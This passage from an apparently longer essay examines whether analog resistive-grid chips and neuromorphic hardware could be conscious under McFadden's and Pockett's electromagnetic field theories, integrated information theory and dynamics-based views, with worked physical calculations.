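Neurons influence the field by firing in step, so that their contributions add up instead of cancelling. A cell that responds to red and a cell that responds to middle C may fire at the same rate but contribute different information, because they are in different parts of the brain and so shape the field differently. The field affects other neurons through voltage-gated ion channels, pores in the membrane that open or close as the voltage across it changes. The effect is small, so it matters mainly to cells that are already close to firing. Their spikes then change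 the field, forming a feedback loop.

McFadden uses this loop to explain willed action. He also thinks it explains why people can follow only one train of thought at a time, since the brain has a single field and anything new must mix with what is already there. The ephaptic experiments on brain slices support the reading step, but they do not show whether the field is conscious.

Most fields do not qualify. In *Carving Nature at its Joints*, McFadden (2023) rules out consciousness in power lines and conventional computers, although he thinks every electromagnetic field has the potential for it. In an absence seizure, a patient loses consciousness even though the brain produces a strong rhythm of 2 to 4 cycles per second. He explains this by arguing that such a regular field carries almost no information.

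McFadden describes the adding and cancelling as wave interference, which can mislead. At 100 cycles per second, an electromagnetic wave in brain tissue is about 550 metres long, so its peaks and troughs cannot form a pattern inside a skull. Any wave-like pattern in the potential comes from the timing of the cells' activity. The field adds the cells' contributions in the same way that a linear grid adds its inputs.

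### The machine McFadden proposes

McFadden suggests two routes to hardware of this kind, one of which is to let it evolve. In the 1990s, a group at the University of Sussex worked with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections users can change. They started from random configurations, kept those that were slightly better at telling two tones apart, and repeated the process for 5,000 generations. The final circuit did the task well. Some of its components had no wired connection to the input or output, but the circuit worked less well without them.

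The group suspected electromagnetic coupling, and McFadden thinks they may have accidentally evolved a field-sensitive circuit. The lack of connecting wires doesn't prove this, because components on one chip share a power supply, and a disturbance in the supply can pass from one circuit to another.

McFadden's other route is to design the coupling, in a machine with three layers. Ordinary logic circuits would process symbols and also generate fields. Resonators, waveguides and antennas would let those fields combine. Field-sensitive transistors or similar detectors would then alter the logic circuits according to the state of the combined field. McFadden calls the architecture "very sketchy" and lists several unsolved problems. For example, outside signals could disturb the fields, and nobody has a method for training such a machine.

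A resistive grid has no role in this design, though it is closer to the brain in one respect. A wave short enough to fit on a chip, say 1 centimetre long in air, has a frequency of 30 gigahertz. *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* (Poom, 2026) points out that the brain's currents change far too slowly to radiate. The currents in a grid also change far too slowly to do so.

### Pockett's field, which causes nothing

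Susan Pockett, a New Zealand neurophysiologist, also identifies consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, but denies that it causes behaviour. In *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process* (2017), she argued that a sensory experience is a spatial electromagnetic pattern, and that hardware could in principle generate the same pattern.

*The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness* (Pockett, 2012) proposes a shape for the pattern, which the philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2012) describes as negative, positive, neutral and positive from the cortex's surface inward. When many synapses near the surface are active together, positive ions flow into the dendrites there and leave the fluid outside negative. The current comes out again lower down and makes the fluid there positive. Pockett connected the pattern with layer 4 of the six-layered cortex. Motor areas lack this layer,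 which would explain why people are not aware of the brain activity that starts a movement.

Her argument against causation rests partly on distance. The field of a small source and sink falls as the inverse cube of the distance, so most conscious patterns would be too far away to affect the neurons that control movement. But a field could influence those neurons indirectly, by altering the timing of spikes nearby, with synapses carrying the result to the motor areas. This is roughly what McFadden proposes.

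Pockett also cites experiments in which people misjudge whether, or when, they willed an action. These show that the feeling of willing is unreliable, but not that experience never affects behaviour.

Percy and colleagues rate Pockett's account of how information becomes conscious as the most detailed mechanism in the 21 theories they reviewed. It includes a minimum strength of 50 square microvolts per hertz between 1 and 100 hertz. If the power is spread evenly over that range, this amounts to a fluctuation of about 70 microvolts, which a grid could easily exceed.

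The shape is harder to produce. An ordinary silicon retina has only one layer of nodes, so it cannot hold four regions stacked in depth. A grid with several rows, such as the 13-row grids in Wen and Boahen's cochlea, could hold them if a circuit drove the rows to suitable voltages. It is unclear whether the pattern would still count if it shrank from the thickness of the cortex to a few rows of transistors. If it did count, the chip would be conscious on Pockett's view, even if no component responded to the grid.

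The same feature makes the theory hard to test. Pockett proposed using electrodes to cancel the local field potential without disturbing the firing of neurons. But reporting an experience is a behaviour, so if the field has no effects and the neurons fire as before, a person whose experience had vanished would still report having it.

### Is the field strong enough?

Percy and colleagues turned CEMI into two conditions to test on a machine. A system whose field carries complex information would have minimal awareness. If the field also reached 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre, the system would have what they call agentic consciousness, in which the field can influence what the system does. Small probes could measure the field at many points, or a simulation could calculate it from the chip's layout.

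Taken literally, the threshold is easy to pass. The field in the 1988 silicon retina can reach about 100 millivolts per millimetre, at least 25 times what the test requires. Diffusor neuron chips pack their nodes more tightly. Braindrop's 4,096 neurons occupy 0.65 square millimetres, which puts neighbours about 13 micrometres apart. If the signal current falls by a fifth from one neuron to the next, as in the experiment by Benjamin and colleagues, the node voltages differ by

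θ ln(1/0.8) ≈ 5.6 millivolts

where θ is the thermal voltage. The field between them is then more than 400 millivolts per millimetre.

An AA battery also passes this test, since it has 1.5 volts between ends about 50 millimetres apart, or 30 millivolts per millimetre. Passing therefore does not show that grids are special.

Percy and colleagues call the literal reading naive. The threshold comes from the human brain, where fields of about that strength can influence neurons, and it need not apply to transistors. Their system-neutral reading depends instead on whether any field in the system changes what one of its working components does. The answer would be a matter of degree, since a very weak field might make one component switch when it was already about to, and leave billions of others unaffected.

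A silicon retina meets this version of the condition if a node voltage counts as a field. Every amplifier compares its receptor's voltage with the grid's, so removing the grid would change the output of every pixel that detects a contrast. On a diffusor neuron chip, current from the grid helps determine when each neuron fires.

The two readings can also conflict in the opposite direction. The chip under salt solution described earlier would work with fields of 1 millivolt per millimetre, so it would fail the literal test even though its neurons would respond to the field much as cortical neurons do.

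### Does the field carry complex information?

CEMI does not yet specify how to measure complexity. Percy and colleagues suggest several possible measures, including how varied the field's spatial pattern is and how unpredictable it is over time.

By any of these measures, the result for a silicon retina depends on the scene. In front of a blank wall, all the nodes settle at nearly the same voltage, so there is almost no field between them. If the lighting flickers, their voltages rise and fall together, producing a regular signal with little information, like the rhythm of a seizure. A detailed scene produces a richer pattern, but the grid blurs it. On a chip 48 pixels wide with L = 10, even a pattern that goes from light to dark and back just once across the full width keeps only 37% of its amplitude.

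A shorter space constant (L) would preserve more detail, but each node would combine fewer inputs. Averaging at a node in a large flat grid reduces independent noise as much as an equally weighted average of about 4πL² inputs would. The table shows the trade-off.

| Space constant (nodes) | Equivalent number of equal inputs | Height kept by stripes 20 nodes apart |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 110 | 53% |
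| 10 | About 1,250 | 9% |

McFadden wants a field that is both unified and rich in information. A single passive grid gains one at the expense of the other.

The complexity condition also does not exclude an ordinary processor, because its wires are surrounded by an intricate, rapidly changing field that reflects the data they carry. Engineers try to suppress such fields, which is a reason to think the fields have little effect, but not that they are simple. McFadden's exclusion of digital computers therefore has to rest on the other condition.

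### Field or wiring?

The case for counting a node voltage as a field begins with the amplifier, whose input is the gate of a field-effect transistor. Charge on the gate creates an electric field across a thin insulator, and this field controls the current on the other side, so it acts on the circuit in the ordinary sense.

The transistors in a laptop work the same way, so if a voltage on a wire counts as a field having an effect, every electronic circuit meets the condition and McFadden can no longer exclude conventional computers. He evidently means something narrower, an influence between components that does not follow the wiring. A grid does not meet that condition, because its signals travel through designed links.

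But the narrower test creates a problem when applied to the brain, because ephaptic coupling also depends on current through a conductor. If current through a resistor counts as wiring, a field theorist needs to explain why current through the salt water around neurons does not.

One possible condition is that the potential at each point combines many sources, as the potential in the fluid around brain cells combines the activity of many cells. A wire in a digital circuit normally takes its voltage from one source at a time, but a node in a resistive grid combines hundreds of inputs, so the grid would meet this condition. So would any analog circuit that adds many currents on a single wire.

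Changing the physical layout provides a sharper test. Poom imagines scattering a network's units while preserving their connections. The network would process its inputs as before, but would no longer produce the same field. Suppose an engineer did this to a resistive grid, moving the nodes to random positions and reconnecting each one to its old neighbours through links of the same resistance. Every node would settle at the same voltage and the chip would produce the same picture, but the field around the nodes would be very different.

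The shape of the field in space therefore makes no difference to what a grid does. In cortex, the position and orientation of cells do seem to matter. When Rebollo and colleagues turned half of a brain slice upside down, that half's rhythm stopped following the other's. McFadden's example of red and middle C also depends on position. This difference between grid and cortex is the best reason for treating a node voltage as wiring, and it gives a consistent way to separate the brain from a laptop.

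| Device | Exceeds 2 millivolts per millimetre | Some voltage affects a component | Each voltage combines many sources | Physical layout matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital chip | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No, except for unwanted interference |
| Silicon retina | Yes, if the scene has enough contrast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diffusor neuron chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chip under salt solution | No, at 1 millivolt per millimetre | Yes | Yes | Yes |

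A defender of the grid can still object, because a purely resistive fluid with N contacts behaves at those contacts exactly like a network with a resistor between every pair. Such a network has N(N − 1)/2 resistors, or about 50 million for 10,000 contacts. If an engineer replaced the salt solution with this network, every silicon neuron would fire as before, although the layout would no longer matter.

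McFadden would have to say that the machine's consciousness had disappeared, or at least changed, while its behaviour stayed the same. This would not be a contradiction, because different causes can have the same effect. But he also argues that fields gave evolving brains new abilities, and in this example the fluid gives the machine no ability that wiring could not. Its advantage is that it has the same effect as 50 million connections without needing wires.

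### Where would a conscious field end?

Fields weaken with distance but have no obvious edge. If consciousness is a field, something must determine where one subject ends and another begins. Gómez-Emilsson (2022), in *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem*, argues that the boundary must be objective and the same from every frame of reference. It must also have physical effects and be useful for computing, or evolution would not have favoured it.

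Many field theorists rely on a threshold, such as the point where the field stands out from background noise. Percy and colleagues, including Gómez-Emilsson, object that a change in the surroundings could then make a system conscious or unconscious without changing the system itself. Because noise fluctuates, parts of the system would also repeatedly cross the threshold. An absolute threshold would not depend on the surroundings, but theorists would have to explain why that particular level matters.

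Nothing in the grid itself marks a border where a signal fades into the noise. In the chain from the worked example, an input of 100 millivolts raises its own node by 5 millivolts, and thermal noise on each 1-picofarad node is about 64 microvolts. The signal falls to the noise level about 44 nodes away. Doubling the input moves that point 7 nodes farther out, and warming the chip moves it inward.

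Gómez-Emilsson would rather look for a boundary in the field's topology, meaning the way its parts connect. A closed pocket in a field either exists or does not. It might also trap energy and vibrate as a whole, so that the vibration at each point carries information about the whole shape. He assumes that the universe is one field of consciousness, which these boundaries divide into individuals. Readers who reject that assumption have less reason to expect topology to determine where a conscious field stops. Gómez-Emilsson has no leading candidate for the feature that would create the pockets.

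He admires devices that let physics solve a problem, such as a soap film, which settles into the shape with the least tension. A resistive grid works similarly, settling where its electrical co-content is lowest. But he distinguishes this kind of computing by a whole system from having a boundary. He is unsure whether even a resonant circuit made from a coil and a capacitor creates a pocket in the field, and a grid of resistors and capacitors does not resonate.

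A grid probably comes closest to meeting the conditions when it uses resistive fuses, which split the mesh into separate regions along the outlines of objects. These breaks are sharp and the chip uses them, but they divide only the circuit. The electric field crosses each open link and is strongest there. Percy and colleagues likewise conclude that present analog and neuromorphic computers would not typically meet the topological conditions.

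### Reproducing the field instead of modelling it

Kitchener and Hales (2022) set a stricter condition in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don’t Think, About Consciousness*. They note that brains, rocks and computers all consist almost entirely of electromagnetic fields from the atom upward, so merely having a field cannot make something conscious. They argue that to be conscious, an artificial system would need components that generate the same electromagnetic phenomena as brain cells, at the same scales of space and time.

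A computer model of the brain has been compared to a model of combustion, which can calculate how much heat a fire gives off without getting hot. A functionalist would reply that some simulations do produce the real thing, since a simulated calculator produces correct sums. The dispute is about whether consciousness is more like the heat or the sums.

A resistive grid carries real currents, but it reproduces few of the phenomena that Kitchener and Hales have in mind. A membrane 5 nanometres thick with 70 millivolts across it contains a field of 14 million millivolts per millimetre. A transistor's insulator can contain a field just as strong. For example, 1 volt across 40 nanometres produces 25 million millivolts per millimetre. But the membrane's field wraps around a branching cell and changes as ions pass through thousands of channels, while the transistor's lies between a gate and a channel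 on a flat piece of silicon.

Kitchener and Hales concede that physics cannot yet specify which field patterns are necessary for consciousness, so anyone building a replica has no rule for deciding what to leave out. Copying everything would mean building a brain, while copying only the slow potential between cells might omit a necessary pattern. Present-day grids copy neither whole cells nor the potential between them, so they fail on either approach.

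### Gold foil, wires and mica

In the 1950s, two laboratories tried distorting the brain's electric field to see whether it mattered. They were testing an early field theory by Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology. Köhler proposed that a figure in view sets up currents in the visual cortex whose pattern has the same structure as the perceived figure. He used the theory to explain figural after-effects, in which looking at one figure for a long time changes the apparent position of another. Lindahl (2016) argues in *Consciousness and Neural Force Fields* that Köhler's account also presupposes that consciousness acts on the brain.

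If Köhler was right, metal in the visual cortex should short-circuit the currents and disturb the perception of shape. Lashley, Chow and Semmes tested this in *An Examination of the Electrical Field Theory of Cerebral Integration* (1951). They laid strips of gold foil on one monkey's visual cortex and inserted gold pins into another's. Both animals could still make the visual discriminations they had learned before the operation.

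Sperry, Miner and Myers (1955) trained cats to tell a triangle from increasingly similar shapes. They then made a criss-cross of cuts in the visual cortex or inserted pieces of tantalum wire, which would short-circuit the currents there. In a companion experiment, Sperry and Miner inserted plates of mica, an insulator that would block the currents. The cats lost some accuracy but could still make fine discriminations.

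The agreement is more impressive because the two laboratories had different expectations. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, Lashley thought that learning depended on the total mass of brain tissue, whereas Sperry believed that individual neurons and connections had specific functions.

Köhler did not accept the results as a refutation. He argued that the metal would disturb the currents less than the experimenters supposed. He also thought the cats had done suspiciously well, since damage that severe should have impaired their vision under any theory.

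Among current field theorists, Pockett accepts that the experiments disproved Köhler's currents, but says that the modern theory concerns local field potentials, which researchers can record. MacIver (2022), in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, argues that the skull impedes outward currents, so the strongest fields run inward, where foil on the surface would hardly affect them. Poom makes the same argument about mica, and adds that the animals may have been using unconscious vision, as people with blindsight do when they respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

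MacIver's reply is a better answer to the foil experiment than to those with wires and mica, which were inserted into the cortex itself. Poom's point about unconscious vision is stronger, because neither laboratory could tell whether its animals were conscious of what they saw. But accepting it means that McFadden cannot claim a brain needs its field to discriminate shapes.

A version of the foil experiment on a chip would separate the two meanings of a field having an effect. Foil that touched the exposed nodes of a silicon retina would bring them all to the same voltage, and the picture would change at once. An insulated sheet of foil just above the nodes would distort the field around them, but the currents through the links and the picture would settle as before. In a chip under salt solution, an insulating sheet pushed into the liquid would force the current to take another route, and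 the neurons would respond differently.

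## Integrated information theory and the claim that a grid could be conscious

According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, consciousness depends on how strongly, and in what pattern, the parts of a physical system affect one another. McFadden thinks it matters whether an influence travels through a field or along a wire, but in IIT it doesn't. If the fields between neurons alter their firing, that influence counts as one more connection. Under IIT, a system doesn't need a rhythm to be conscious, and its state doesn't even need to change.

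The theory is still relevant to resistive grids because it concerns hardware, not programs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the integration must be physical, not merely functional. A real grid and a program that calculates its voltages can therefore score differently on the theory's measure. Simple grids score high on it, and Tononi has accepted that a suitable grid would be conscious.

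### What the theory measures

Tononi starts from experience and works back to the hardware. Every experience, he argues, is specific (this one and no other) and unified (the left and right halves of a scene belong to one experience). The physical system behind it must have matching properties. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version, which treats a system as a set of units that meet these conditions:

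- Each unit has a finite number of states, such as on and off, and changes state in discrete steps.
- Each unit can take a difference and make a difference, meaning that other units affect its state and its state affects theirs.
- An experimenter could in principle set each unit's state separately and observe what follows.

Integrated information, or φ (phi), measures how much a system loses when someone cuts it in two and feeds random noise into the severed connections. For the system's effects on itself, the loss is

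φ = p log₂(p/p_cut)

where p is the probability that the present state leads to a particular next state, and p_cut is the probability of the same next state after the cut.

Suppose two on-off units, A and B, each copy the other. The next state is certain, so its probability p is 1. If a cut replaces the signal from A to B with noise, B ends up in the right state only half the time, so p_cut is ½ and φ is 1 bit. Suppose instead that B copies A but nothing runs from B to A. A cut from B to A then changes nothing, so φ is 0, because the cut that does the least damage, allowing for its size, determines the result. A system that passes signals in only one direction therefore always scores zero. The same test applies to causes as well as effects, and the lower of the two scores counts.

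Many overlapping sets of units can have some φ, but under the theory only the set with the highest value is conscious, and everything outside it is treated as a fixed background. A second quantity, Φ (big phi), corresponds to the amount of consciousness. It adds up all the causes and effects that groups of units within the set have, and the ways these overlap. In simulations by Albantakis and colleagues, Φ was 7.65 for a ring of six units, each copying the one before it, and 6,747 for a lattice of six units with more varied connections.

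A unit that is off still contributes to Φ, because it could have been on. When Albantakis and colleagues switched off one unit in a network of five, Φ rose somewhat from 10.79, but when they fixed that unit permanently in the off state, Φ fell to 3.31.

### Aaronson's objection and Tononi's reply

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that very simple systems could have an enormous Φ. He used an earlier version of the measure, which divides a system into the two parts that affect each other least and measures the information that still passes between them.

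Aaronson's example multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix, an operation similar to the error correction in a DVD player. Almost every output depends on almost every input, so every way of splitting the system in two loses a lot of information, and Φ is half of all the information in the system. If n were about 10¹⁴, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Aaronson added that a sparse network, in which each gate connects to only a few others, could have much the same property. He allowed that a large Φ might be necessary for consciousness but denied that it could be sufficient.

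Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quoted and answered in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the result and offered an even simpler case, saying that a flat square grid of XOR gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1, would be conscious if it were large enough. Aaronson noted that Φ for such a grid grows as the square root of the number of gates. This is because a cut through the middle of a square of a million gates severs about 1,000 links. A cut through a line of gates severs only one, so a line has a tiny Φ however long it is. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, pointed out that the square-root result can hold even if every gate stays at 0.

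Tononi defended this conclusion partly by describing the experience of looking at a blank wall. He argued that the experience contains countless locations, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far, even though it seems empty. In his view, something physical must account for these relations, and a grid has the right connections to do so. Aaronson objected that a rope also looks structured, with every point lying between others, yet the theory assigns almost no integrated information to a line of gates.

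They also disagreed about evidence. Tononi cited the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, but lacks lateral connections among its basic modules. Removing it hardly affects consciousness, as IIT would predict. Aaronson asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness of its own. He argued that if we can't use common sense to rule out a conscious mesh of gates, we can't use it to establish that the cerebellum is unconscious either.

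This is a good objection to using the cerebellum as evidence for IIT, but it doesn't show that the grid is unconscious. Aaronson's case for that rests on what people mean by "conscious". He compared IIT to a thermometer that anyone would throw away because it reads boiling water as colder than ice.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, take a position between the two. They argue that a high Φ need not mean a rich mental life. An inactive grid would experience only an empty, unchanging space, without even the passage of time. This makes Tononi's conclusion less extravagant, but the grid would still have an experience.

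### Grids and the feeling of space

*Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (Haun and Tononi, 2019) developed the argument about the blank wall into a detailed proposal. It described experienced space as a collection of spots. For almost any spot, a person can find another that partly overlaps it, another that merges with it into a larger spot, and another that contains it or lies inside it. In this account, these relations together make space feel extended.

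They then simulated a line of eight on-off units, each connected to itself and its nearest neighbours. Of the 255 possible groups of units, 133 had a cause and an effect that did not reduce to those of their parts. In 117 of these, the overlaps followed the same pattern as the spots. An almost randomly wired network with the same number of units and connections had 153 such groups, but none fitted the pattern. The pattern extended to two dimensions in a flat hexagonal grid, the layout of Mead and Mahowald's chip.

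The result shows that a grid's causes and effects can have the same structure as experienced space. Concluding that the grid experiences anything requires assuming that IIT is correct. Haun and Tononi also did not calculate Φ for their line of units, so they did not answer Aaronson's point about lines.

Their proposal predicts that strengthening the lateral connections in a person's visual cortex should change how far apart things look, even if the neurons' activity stays the same. In an experiment they cite, people repeatedly saw two points flash at the same time. Afterwards, other points, spaced farther apart than the trained pair, looked closer together than before. This fits the prediction, although the training may also have changed how the neurons responded.

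In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) simulated a system that closely resembles a silicon retina. Seven light receptors fed seven middle units, which drove four muscles that turned the eye, and no layer sent signals back. The middle units had weak connections to their neighbours in one version and none in the other. Both versions usually turned the eye toward a spot of light within 50 time steps, and their overall responses had a correlation of 0.97. By IIT's rules, only the version with these connections had the structure of experienced space, a difference that an observer could hardly detect from the system's behaviour.

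### Applying the theory to a resistive grid

IIT's rules settle some questions about a real chip, but others require inference, because nobody has calculated φ for a resistive grid.

In a resistive grid, raising the voltage at either of two linked nodes raises it at the other, so every node both affects its neighbours and is affected by them. It follows directly from the circuit that the grid passes integrated information theory's test for two-way influence, which a one-way chain fails.

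Signals in the 1988 silicon retina travel only one way, from receptor to grid to amplifier, so under the theory the receptors and output amplifiers cannot belong to any conscious set that includes the grid. Only the grid, with its 2,304 nodes, remains a candidate, and any experience it had would not include the picture the chip sends out. In Mahowald's later chip, the grid fed back to the receptors, so they might also belong to the set.

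A dark scene would not disqualify the mesh, since inactive nodes still count. But SCAMP-5's blur network would probably not qualify between blur instructions, because its open switches prevent its nodes from affecting each other at any voltage. An open resistive fuse is different because it would conduct if the voltages were closer together.

**Passive averaging.** A node in a resistive grid can behave much like one of Haun and Tononi's units. In the worked example of a chain with 10-kilo-ohm links and 1 picofarad per node, the voltage of a node 1.7 nanoseconds later is roughly

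Vₙ(next) ≈ 0.67Vₙ + 0.17(Vₙ₋₁ + Vₙ₊₁)

The node's own input contributes less than 0.2%. A node depends on itself four times as strongly as on each neighbour, the same ratio as in the simulation. But in the simulation, one active neighbour gives an inactive unit a 50% chance of turning on, and two give it a 97% chance. In the passive chain, by contrast, a neighbour that rises by 100 millivolts raises the node by 17 millivolts, and nothing amplifies that change into a switch between states.

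Linearity alone does not disqualify the grid under IIT. Aaronson's matrix is linear, and so is an XOR gate, which adds modulo 2. IIT 4.0 is hard to apply to the grid because the theory requires a finite set of states, while a node's voltage varies continuously.

**Choosing the states.** The score would depend on how many levels the voltage is divided into. With 1,000 levels across a 5-volt range, random noise on one neighbour would spread a node's next voltage over about 170 levels, so cutting that link could lose several bits. With two levels, high and low, the neighbour would often make no difference within a single step. In theory, the correct division is the one that gives the highest score. Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the score stays finite as the number of levels grows. On a chip, thermal noise might keep the score from growing without limit, because levels finer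 than about 64 microvolts would make the next state uncertain and so reduce p.

The same search must cover every way of dividing the chip into units, from single transistors to blocks of many nodes, and every length of time step. The calculation also requires that the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Individual nodes approximately meet this requirement, because the circuit equation contains only present voltages and inputs. Blocks of nodes generally don't, because if a block's state is its average voltage, the next average also depends on how the voltage varies inside the block, and earlier averages provide information about that variation.

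According to Barrett and colleagues, a single division with this kind of memory is enough to leave the result undefined. They conclude that φ has no definite value for brains, and that nobody has computed it for any realistic model of a physical system. The same problem appears to apply to a resistive grid. IIT gives reasons to take seriously the possibility that a grid is conscious, but in its present form it cannot be used to determine whether it is.

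### Computers and neuromorphic chips

The theory's supporters are more definite about ordinary computers. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that a digital computer would experience next to nothing, even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the principle with three circuits that count coins. The circuits each have three on-off units, give the same output and step through equivalent sequences of states. Two of them have Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64, while the third splits into two smaller systems because some of its connections run only one way.

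Because the objection is to the arrangement of the computer's parts rather than to silicon, neuromorphic hardware could qualify where an ordinary computer does not, provided that its parts physically affect one another in the right pattern. Neuromorphic hardware does not necessarily have that pattern. In a simulation by Albantakis and colleagues, a network whose signals all passed through one central unit broke up into small systems with low Φ. The digital network that delivers Neurogrid's spikes might have a similar effect. If so, Mead and Mahowald's much simpler mesh would be the better candidate for consciousness.

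No test of a chip's performance could settle whether a grid is conscious. A circuit without feedback can reproduce any input-output behaviour of a circuit with feedback, yet IIT assigns it no consciousness. Support for the theory has to come from people, and the best evidence is from studies that apply magnetic pulses to the brain. In awake people, the electrical response is varied and spreads widely across the cortex, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and uniform. These results don't test the claim about grids. Barrett and colleagues consider them encouraging for IIT, but note that they also fit weaker versions of the theory and arguably its rivals.

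### Barrett's version for physical fields

Because IIT's units and states are hard to choose, one of the theory's sympathetic critics proposed replacing them with a field. In *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics*, Barrett (2014) argued that physics describes the world in terms of continuous fields, so a fundamental theory of consciousness should too. He suggested that consciousness arises from integrated information in the configuration of a field. In practice this would be the electromagnetic field, since no other field forms complex structures on the scale of a brain.

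His example is a photodiode. Earlier versions of IIT assigned it 1 bit because it is either on or off. But the electrons in its wire constantly move among many states, and a description of the field would give a different figure. The 1-bit figure therefore depends on an observer's decision to treat the device as a switch. *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019) also argues for a formula that applies directly to fields, because nobody would then have to choose how to divide up the system.

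Unlike Pockett and McFadden, Barrett treats the brain's field and its neurons as inseparable, with the neurons providing the structure that sustains a complex field. He rejects the idea that a slice of cortex with its outgoing connections cut could still contribute to a conscious report through its field, because cutting the connections would also change the field.

IIT 4.0 and Barrett's version could give different results for a resistive grid. If the nodes are the units, scattering them while keeping their connections, as in Poom's thought experiment, would not change the result under IIT 4.0. It might change the result under Barrett's version, because the field would change. Barrett's version would also remove the problem of continuous voltages, but it would have to include the fields in every wire and transistor as well as those between nodes.

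Barrett offered no formula, and in 2026 he and his colleagues were still calling for one. Without a formula, his proposal gives no basis for ranking a resistive grid above an ordinary processor, whose field is at least as intricate.

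## Would a grid meet the conditions of dynamics-based views?

Dynamics-based views hold that consciousness depends on what the hardware is physically doing, so an inactive grid cannot be conscious, whereas integrated information theory can count one as conscious. Proponents of dynamics-based views take the brain's electrical activity as their model, and each names features a conscious machine would need. Chips already have some of these features, but others may require something close to a living body.

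### Godfrey-Smith's case for rhythms

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) notes that nervous systems combine targeted signals between cells with large-scale rhythms, which come largely from ion movements too weak to set off a spike. He conjectures that this combination is central to felt experience.

Part of his evidence comes from flies. Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates, so they could tell which object a fly was attending to from the flicker in its brain activity. Flies usually attend to the larger one. When the group activated a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, attention shifted to it, and the brain's own rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronized with its flicker. Godfrey-Smith concedes that it would be more convincing to change the rhythm and see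 attention follow. He cites one human study of that more direct kind, in which people did better at memory tasks when an electrical device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronous, but this doesn't show that their experience changed.

Godfrey-Smith also argues from experience, which at any moment includes mood, energy level and background sounds as well as the object of attention. A rhythm that many influences modulate at once could explain this mixture. The philosopher Ned Block objected that electric lights flicker at many frequencies, so if rhythms mattered much to consciousness, modern lighting should have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question and left it open.

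Godfrey-Smith thinks a machine would need hardware in which the sizes and shapes of the parts affect how the rhythms keep going, with something like cell membranes at the nodes. In the 2023 talk he adds that it would need a point of view, which animals get from senses, action and the processing that links them. All of this must be physically present in the machine, not just modelled. The machine would not have to be alive, and it might not have to be large, since a fly has about 200,000 neurons, fewer than the million on the Neurogrid system.

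### Biological computationalism

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru accept that the brain computes but deny that its computation is a program that could run on any hardware. They call this position biological computationalism.

On their account, the brain's computation is hybrid because its discrete and continuous processes affect each other. Some neurons never spike and instead respond with a smoothly varying voltage, which can carry more information per second than a train of spikes.

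The brain's scales are also inseparable, because ion channels, dendrites, circuits and brain-wide rhythms affect one another so closely that a change at one scale changes the whole computation. The brain has no equivalent of a laptop's instruction set, the fixed list of operations that the processor accepts, which separates programs from transistors so that the same program can run on different chips.

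Milinkovic's third defining property is energy. A brain has little energy to spare, which limits what it can represent, how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable. In the talk, the third condition is instead that activity and structure shape each other, and energy is the reason they do. For example, some neurons save energy by adjusting their potassium conductances instead of adding sodium channels that would let them fire faster.

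Milinkovic and Aru support the point about scales with a measure of how strongly small-scale and large-scale brain activity depend on each other. The dependence was stronger in wakefulness than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Under ketamine it sometimes stayed the same or increased. It was also weaker in REM sleep than in wakefulness, which fits the theory poorly because people woken from REM sleep often report vivid dreams.

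Milinkovic and Aru regard their conditions as necessary at best, and their list as incomplete. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, think the link between these conditions and consciousness is still partly implicit. Milinkovic and Aru appeal to the unity and continuity of experience, but do not fully explain why hybrid activity or inseparable scales should be part of what consciousness is, rather than just features of how biology happens to produce it.

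### Why a passive grid has no rhythm

A resistive grid's voltages are continuous and change in real time, but without a changing input they only settle. The co-content E, the quantity that a grid minimises, shows why. The derivative of E with respect to a node's voltage is the net current leaving that node, so

C dVₙ/dt = −∂E/∂Vₙ

and the rate at which E itself changes is

dE/dt = Σ (∂E/∂Vₙ)(dVₙ/dt) = −C Σ (dVₙ/dt)²

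The right side is negative whenever any voltage is changing, so E can only fall. A rhythm is impossible because it would have to return all the voltages, and therefore E, to earlier values. The same argument covers saturating links and resistive fuses, because they also have a co-content.

A grid can still pass on a rhythm from elsewhere. With a settling time of 1 millisecond, a rhythm of 25 cycles per second spreads almost exactly as far as a steady signal. To generate a rhythm, the grid needs circuits at its nodes that supply energy.

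### Ten cells that carry waves

Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco (2003), in *Log-Domain Implementation of Complex Dynamics Reaction-Diffusion Neural Networks*, built a chip with such nodes. Each cell has two changing quantities, u and v, which affect each other and spread to neighbouring cells. Equations of this type have the general form

∂u/∂t = f(u, v) + Dᵤ∇²u
∂v/∂t = g(u, v) + Dᵥ∇²v

where f and g describe what happens inside a cell and the constants Dᵤ and Dᵥ set how strongly u and v spread. If f were only a leak and an input, and v were absent, the first equation would describe a passive grid. On this chip f is nonlinear, so a cell can amplify a disturbance before passing it on.

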